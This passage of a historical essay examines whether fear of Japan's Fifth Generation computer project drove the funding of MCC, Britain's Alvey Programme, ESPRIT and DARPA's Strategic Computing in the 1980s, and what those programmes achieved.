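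Weizenbaum believed that the real case for an American project was military. The book quotes a Pentagon official who offered to fund one if someone could think of a good defence application. Feigenbaum and McCorduck insist that there are other compelling reasons, but Weizenbaum searched the next forty pages and found none. He overstated this, since the book's economic argument is a reason, whatever its faults. He also opened his review by comparing the book's rhetoric to that of Goebbels, which gave Feigenbaum and McCorduck an easy way to avoid his argument. In their exchange of letters that December, the three argued mostly about tone. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called him "the Torquemada of computing" and said that the robot companion for old people, which had horrified him, was a joke. They did not answer his challenge to identify the work in which John von Neumann had supposedly argued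 that computers would never be intelligent.

### What people were afraid of

Feigenbaum and McCorduck sometimes wrote as if machines with human-level intelligence were close. They called reasoning machines a "singularity", an event after which the future can't be predicted, and quoted Fortune magazine on the arrival of a nonhuman intelligence to rival mankind's. But the losses they warned of were in industry, living standards and national defence. When Clive Sinclair, the British computer maker who endorsed their book, wrote "If we lose, we are out of the game," he was thinking of his industry.

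This fits Muehlhauser's conclusion about the boom, though he calls the evidence for it mixed. The collection of predictions he studied has only three published between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for something like human-level AI. Two came from Hans Moravec, who later reviewed Newquist's book, and one from another researcher, David Waltz. All three were extrapolated from the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser also looked at a 1982 Fortune article that opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution. He thinks the comparison was a hook, because the rest of the article was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

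So the main fear was of losing a market for useful, specialised programs and the computers to run them. Some leading researchers thought even that market was overrated. In a 1984 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes, Marvin Minsky of MIT and Roger Schank of Yale said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had finally made practical.

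## Did fear of Japan drive the funding of MCC, Strategic Computing and Alvey?

Many writers credit fear of Japan for the funding of MCC, the Strategic Computing Initiative and the Alvey Programme, which went ahead despite the doubters. Their claim is that without the Japanese announcement of October 1981, these programmes would have been smaller, started later or never existed. Many people did mention Japan when they asked for funds, but that alone doesn't prove the claim, since people who want funds use whatever argument works.

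The evidence is best for Strategic Computing. DARPA commissioned a history of it from Alex Roland and Philip Shiman of Duke University, then withdrew its funding before they had finished. Their book, *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes a wider worry about Japan that predated the Fifth Generation project. In 1979 the Defense Department started a programme to improve the chips in American weapons, and was prepared to spend $320.5 million on it over six years. Officials feared that Japanese firms would drive American chip makers out of business and leave the armed forces dependent on Japan. An American official in 1982 could therefore fear Japanese chips without believing that ICOT would ever build a reasoning machine. Fear of Japan could do much to drive a programme even if the Fifth Generation itself had very little influence on it.

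### MCC

Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, Florida. He was partly answering an appeal from Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, who had written to the presidents of American computer companies when he learned of the Japanese plan. "I got on the horn and started screaming," Dertouzos recalled. The companies hired Bobby Ray Inman, an admiral who had directed the National Security Agency, to run the consortium, MCC, and based it in Austin, Texas. It had nineteen members when it opened in September 1983.

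MCC's members remained competitors and shared only research. The fee to join was $150,000 at first and later $1 million, and each company then paid for the research programmes that interested it. MCC held the patents, and for the first three years it licensed them only to the companies that had funded the work.

MCC began with four subjects: chip packaging, software, computer-aided design and computer architecture. The architecture programme included AI, databases and parallel processing, so it overlapped with ICOT's work. Doug Lenat's CYC project, for example, tried to give a computer the common sense that McCarthy had found missing in Tokyo. The other three subjects covered ordinary problems of designing and making computers, which American firms would have faced without ICOT.

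Before Congress changed the law in 1984, the legal position of research consortia such as MCC was uncertain, although some later accounts say they were illegal. According to Multinational Monitor (1984), the Justice Department had given MCC an informal go-ahead, but competitors could still sue a joint venture for damages under the antitrust laws. Robert Price of Control Data complained that the department "seems to enjoy the uncertainty". Later that year Congress cut the damages that joint research ventures could face by two-thirds. This made consortia safer, and companies had registered more than 173 of them by 1991, but MCC had opened before the change.

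IBM and AT&T, the two largest companies Norris might have recruited, stayed out. Citing Newquist, Roland and Shiman say that recent scrutiny by the Justice Department had left both companies "gun shy". This is plausible, because the department had ended long antitrust cases against them only in January 1982. But IBM also needed partners less than the companies that joined. Many of MCC's early members made mainframes, a market that IBM dominated, and were under financial pressure, so they had a reason to share research costs whatever Japan did.

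The Japanese announcement affected when MCC started, since Dertouzos and Norris were reacting to it within months. Some shared research was probably coming anyway. Forty American firms founded another cooperative in 1982 to pay for university research on semiconductors, where Japanese competition was already hurting them. Without the Fifth Generation project, MCC would probably have started later and done less work on AI.

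The companies put about $300 million into MCC over its first eight years and took no government money for much of that time. MCC was reportedly the largest single customer of both Symbolics and LMI, so it helped sustain the Lisp machine boom that Newquist covered. Its membership and research changed over the years, and fourteen companies grew out of it. The board voted to close it in June 2000, seven years after the Japanese project ended.

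### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain fits the claim best. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for the government's science funding council, and support for the field shrank. Japan later invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project. In October 1981 the Department of Industry sent a group of academics, civil servants and business people to Tokyo, where they attended the conference and looked into working with the Japanese.

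Britain's main computer maker, ICL, was then negotiating with Fujitsu to secure its survival. Those talks suggested that Japanese companies would cooperate only in a few narrow areas. The group decided that Britain would do better to copy the Japanese approach than to join the project. The government set up a committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, and the committee's report became the basis for the Alvey programme.

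Japan thus prompted the Alvey Programme and supplied part of its design. The deeper problem was the decline of the British computer industry, which would have existed without ICOT. But Margaret Thatcher's government disliked subsidising industry, so it probably needed an unusually strong reason to fund such a programme. Of the three programmes, Alvey is the least likely to have existed without the Japanese announcement.

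The Alvey programme cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and companies the rest. It ran until 1990 and covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with machines. AI researchers regained much of the support they had lost in the 1970s, although AI was only one of the four subjects. The official evaluation found that Alvey had met many of its technical aims and had taught companies and universities to work together, but had not made the industry competitive. Fujitsu bought 80 percent of the British computer maker ICL in 1990.

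In 1984 the European Community started ESPRIT, its own programme of joint research by companies and universities. The first phase cost about 1.5 billion European currency units, and the companies paid half. A mid-1980s paper that the Nautilus Institute (2012) put online lists the European projects among the results of the attention Japan had drawn to computing, but gives no evidence that the projects depended on that attention.

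### Kahn's plan and Cooper's pitch

Robert Kahn wanted a bigger computing programme at DARPA before Japan announced the Fifth Generation project. Kahn, who had helped design the ARPANET and the basic protocols of the internet, took over the agency's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. The federal government had paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s but only 15 percent by 1979, and he thought universities had more good researchers than they had money to employ.

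Kahn also believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, likewise traces the idea to the promise of these technologies. By 1982 Kahn had raised his office's budget to $82 million a year, and he wanted far more.

Kahn's opportunity came when Robert Cooper became director of DARPA in July 1981. The Reagan administration had begun a huge military build-up, and Cooper's superior told him it planned to double the defence budget in five years. Cooper asked his staff for new ideas. Kahn's suggestion reached Cooper that autumn, just as Japan was presenting its plan. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

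Over the next two years DARPA wrote three main versions of the proposal, and the rival changed from one to the next:

| Version | Cost | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | $648–730 million over six years | Japan |
| May 1983 | $689 million for the first phase of a ten-year programme | The Soviet Union |
| October 1983 | About $600 million for the first five years | Enemies with larger forces |

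In the first version, Kahn argued that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, which he called "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". But he requested more money over six years than MITI later spent in ten. The summary and introduction of the final version, published as DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), do not mention Japan. They promise greater national security and economic strength, and new ways for American forces to hold out against superior numbers.

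Cooper thought that neither generals nor members of Congress would pay for faster chips and cleverer software unless they could see what they would get. Kahn objected that nobody could say in advance what basic research would produce, and compared the demand to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out, but Cooper won. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* points out that DARPA chose applications that would appeal to each of the armed services: a robotic vehicle for the army, a "pilot's associate" for the air force and battle management software for the navy. The vehicle, the most ambitious of the three, was meant to drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back.

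Two senior computer scientists on the Defense Science Board panel that studied these military uses disagreed with their colleagues. One of them, Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. His objection did not concern Japan, and it came too late to stop the programme.

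Congress worried more about Japan than DARPA did. Feigenbaum testified before a House committee and made a strong impression, although many computer scientists compared him to Chicken Little. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He wanted DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year.

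Cooper and Kahn had both been to Japan and had concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and were taking the wrong approach. Cooper still cited the Japanese threat to argue for Strategic Computing. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument. Reagan signed the bill that funded the programme on December 8, 1983.

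### A cause or a sales argument

Cooper's confession supports the view that Japan was only a sales argument, as do Kahn's ambitions, which dated from 1979. The two men most responsible for Strategic Computing did not believe in the threat. Defence money was also so plentiful that another argument might have worked as well. Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, did not need to mention Japan, and it received $400 million in new money at about the same time, eight times the first-year budget of Strategic Computing.

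On the other side, if Congress paid because it was afraid of Japan, that fear was a cause of the funding, even if Cooper, who encouraged it, thought it was exaggerated. Battista's complaint is good evidence of the fear. He was accusing DARPA of taking Japan too lightly, so he was not repeating its pitch, and he had no research programme of his own to sell.

Kahn had been rebuilding his budget since 1979 with some success, but by its third year Strategic Computing was due to receive $150 million, nearly twice what his whole office had in 1982. This was additional money, so DARPA did not have to take it from existing research.

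Cooper's account of his own motives calls for some caution because he gave it about a decade later, when the Fifth Generation project had already disappointed people and it was easy to say that he had never been fooled. DARPA's documents are no more reliable. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes the historians' account of asking DARPA veterans to name one document from the programme that they could accept at face value. The veterans could not think of one. The absence of Japan from the opening of the 1983 plan therefore proves little about why DARPA wanted the money, or about what Cooper was telling members of Congress in private.

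Roland and Shiman call it "futile" to guess whether Strategic Computing would have happened without Japan. They name Japan as one of four influences, along with Kahn's technical ideas, Reagan's military build-up and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. This is a reasonable position for historians, but the evidence favours some answers over others. DARPA would almost certainly have asked for a larger computing programme anyway, because Kahn already wanted one and the administration was looking for military technology to fund. Fear of Japan probably made Congress agree sooner and provide more money. It is much less likely that there would have been no programme at all without it.

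### What DARPA got for a billion dollars

DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to the accounts that Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The plan depended on expert systems improving enormously. The robotic vehicle alone needed one with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The hardware became fast enough, but the companies that DARPA hired could not produce a general expert system for all three applications, so its contractors had to write separate software for each.

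Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt on the road all interfered with the vehicle's vision system, as did the glitter of low autumn sun on pebbles in the road surface. Engineers once added a camera that turned to follow the curves, and the vehicle swerved from side to side until it ran off the road.

Strategic Computing also lost money after Congress passed a law in 1985 to reduce the federal deficit. The cuts fell heavily on it because Reagan had protected his missile defence programme. If fear of Japan helped win the funding in 1983, it wasn't strong enough to protect it three years later, even though the Fifth Generation project was still running.

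In November 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a New York University computer scientist, took over DARPA's computing office. In 1983 he had expected artificial intelligence to take a couple of centuries. He thought DARPA should back technologies that were already advancing, as a surfer catches a wave, and that AI was not one of them. He ended the contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, the two companies working on general expert systems, and favoured parallel computing.

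His cuts hurt AI researchers, but they probably did not cause the failure. *ARPA and SCI* argues persuasively that expert systems had already stopped improving as they grew, and that computers of the time were far too slow for the methods that later made self-driving cars work. Roland and Shiman put more weight on the constant turnover of managers and on DARPA's inability to make the separate parts work together, though they also conclude that the programme mostly went where the technology allowed.

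DARPA did get useful results from the money. Speech recognition met or exceeded the 1983 goals, and the navy received two working planning systems. A program called DART helped the armed forces plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director at the time claimed that within months DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years. *ARPA and SCI* points out that this claim may reflect the cost of wars, or how badly the military had planned its transport before, as much as DART's value.

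By the end of the 1980s DARPA had quietly replaced machine intelligence with "high performance computing" as its goal. Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993, three months after the Fifth Generation project formally closed.
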